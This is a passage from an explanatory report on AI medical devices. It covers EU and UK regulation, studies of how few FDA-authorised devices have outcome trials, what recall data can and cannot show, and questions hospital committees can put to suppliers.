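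The AI Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would postpone them until as late as 2 August 2028, but manufacturers can rely on the later date only once the amendment is in force. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the device rules under which most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Regardless of these proposals, the Medical Device Regulation already requires a clinical evaluation.

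Britain regulates AI devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Much stand-alone software falls into the lowest risk class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of it into classes that require outside assessment. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale. The MHRA runs the AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators test how to collect evidence for difficult products. In September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care. In October 2026 British and American officials were still discussing how to regulate generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

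### How much evidence authorised devices have

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for clinical trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
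| Results published in a journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death or serious illness | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the 34 trials, 25 enrolled 500 patients or fewer, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and only nine reported results for any subgroup. Companies sponsored 32 of them. The count of prospective trials is slightly too high, because a more detailed table in the same paper classes four of the 34 as retrospective.

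Abulibdeh and colleagues found three devices that had been tested on outcomes, but this is probably an undercount. They found trials mainly through registry numbers in the FDA's summaries, which describe the evidence available when a device was authorised, so a trial that began later would usually not appear there. An automated literature search may have caught some of these later trials, but the researchers accept that they could have missed unregistered studies and companies' unpublished tests. The other 1,354 devices were therefore not necessarily untested.

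Epic sold its first sepsis model without FDA clearance, so the model is a poor example of the FDA's standards, although it is also cited as an example of what goes wrong with untested devices. If anything, it suggests that hospitals should worry at least as much about models missing from the FDA's list.

The number of test sites is more relevant to validation across cohorts, but only 127 of the 691 devices that Lin and colleagues studied had a public summary that reported it. The median was four. Results from four sites do little to predict performance at a fifth, as the wide prediction interval for the four sepsis AUROCs showed. Only 31 summaries described the patients' demographics.

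Among the summaries that reported the number of patients, the median was 300. If 10% of 300 patients have the disease and the device detects 27 of those 30, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 97%. Testers can narrow this interval by including a larger share of patients with the disease, but then the study can't directly measure the positive predictive value (PPV) in ordinary practice.

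### Whether every device needs an outcome trial

Abulibdeh and colleagues want models tested on diverse past data before clearance, in a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and then in a trial of patient outcomes with at least 2,000 patients.

A manufacturer could reply that most of these devices are low-risk aids and that an outcome trial would be disproportionate. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices. Those in the study by Lin and colleagues include software that measures brain structures on a scan and a function that corrects PET images for movement. A trial of whether patients live longer when software measures part of their brain would be expensive and would almost certainly show no difference, even if the measurements were excellent.

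This reply is largely right about outcome trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not classify the 1,357 devices by risk or by how much they decide on their own, so we can't tell from their figures how many should have had such a trial. They also did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI. A single minimum trial size would suit few devices. With 1,000 patients in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to about 6.5%, which is a larger effect than most alerts are likely to have.

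But companies should publish the missing accuracy data even for low-risk devices. A company that has tested its software at four hospitals can publish the results from each at almost no cost. Some devices, such as software that gives a doctor a reason to withhold treatment, also need an outcome trial. A proportionate way to decide which devices need one would be to check whether they meet the conditions that made accuracy data sufficient for mammography software.

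### What recalls can and can't show

If weak testing before sale lets bad devices through, untested devices should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60 of 950 AI devices had been involved in 182 recalls. 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all 510(k) devices. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7).

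Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, using data from Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*. The simple percentages point the same way:

| | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
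| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The last two rows suggest another explanation. Hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to a model, and a company adding AI to a scanner may be less likely to report a clinical study of it. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for hardware and other features, the estimated risk of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals overlapped almost entirely. Lee and colleagues adjusted for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, but not for hardware, so their figure of 2.8 may exaggerate the benefit of validation.

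Recalls are a poor measure of a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a weak battery, a cracked probe handle and images that could appear flipped. Only a few concern wrong predictions, such as the recall of a device whose low sensitivity delayed diagnosis. A model that predicts twice the true risk at one hospital is unlikely to be recalled, because nobody will notice the error unless that hospital checks the model's calibration.

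### What hospital committees ask

Authorisation leaves so much open that hospitals have to set their own requirements, and they have many evaluation frameworks to choose from. López Medina, Oliveros-Navarro and colleagues, in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI*, found 46, most of them meant for research rather than for deciding whether to use a product. They judged only 11.4% to be rigorous, meaning that the framework required an independent external dataset and considered how the study was designed. This standard is harsh on reporting checklists, which don't try to set such requirements, and it makes no exception for a hospital that builds a model only for its own use. Only 24.4% of the frameworks addressed human oversight, which is more worrying for a committee that has to decide who responds to an alert.

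Some frameworks are meant for buyers. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on governance, risk and bias assessment, monitoring and staff training. In England, the National Health Service's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria cover clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. A product can meet those criteria and still predict badly for a hospital's own patients, so the hospital has to ask about accuracy separately.

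*ONC HTI-1*, part of a handbook on hospital governance of AI, includes an intake checklist that requires suppliers to provide the 31 facts that federal rules used to demand. The hospital's own developers must provide the same facts. The handbook predates the repeal and warns that a supplier who refuses is breaking certification rules. That warning will soon no longer apply, but the list is still a good basis for a contract.

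Combined with the evidence in the earlier sections, it leads to questions such as these:

| Question for the supplier | Answer that should worry the committee |
|---|---|
| Which patients and which decision is the model for? | Any adult in hospital, with no decision named |
| Is it an authorised device, and for what use? If not, which exemption applies? | It is authorised, but for another use |
| What were the results at each test site, for this version? | One AUROC for all sites together |
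| How well calibrated was it, and how many alerts would we get a day at our threshold? | Nobody has measured either |
| Does it use anything that staff record because they already suspect the condition? | Yes, antibiotic orders |
| Can we run it silently on our own patients before we commit? | Only after we sign |
| Who can change the model, and how will we hear about it? | The supplier updates it without notice |

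The clinicians who will receive the output usually want to know what they should do when an alert appears, how often alerts will be false, whether they can overrule one and who is responsible if they do. The silent evaluation will show how often alerts are false. The committee has to answer the other questions, and should do so before that evaluation ends, while it is still easy to reject the model.
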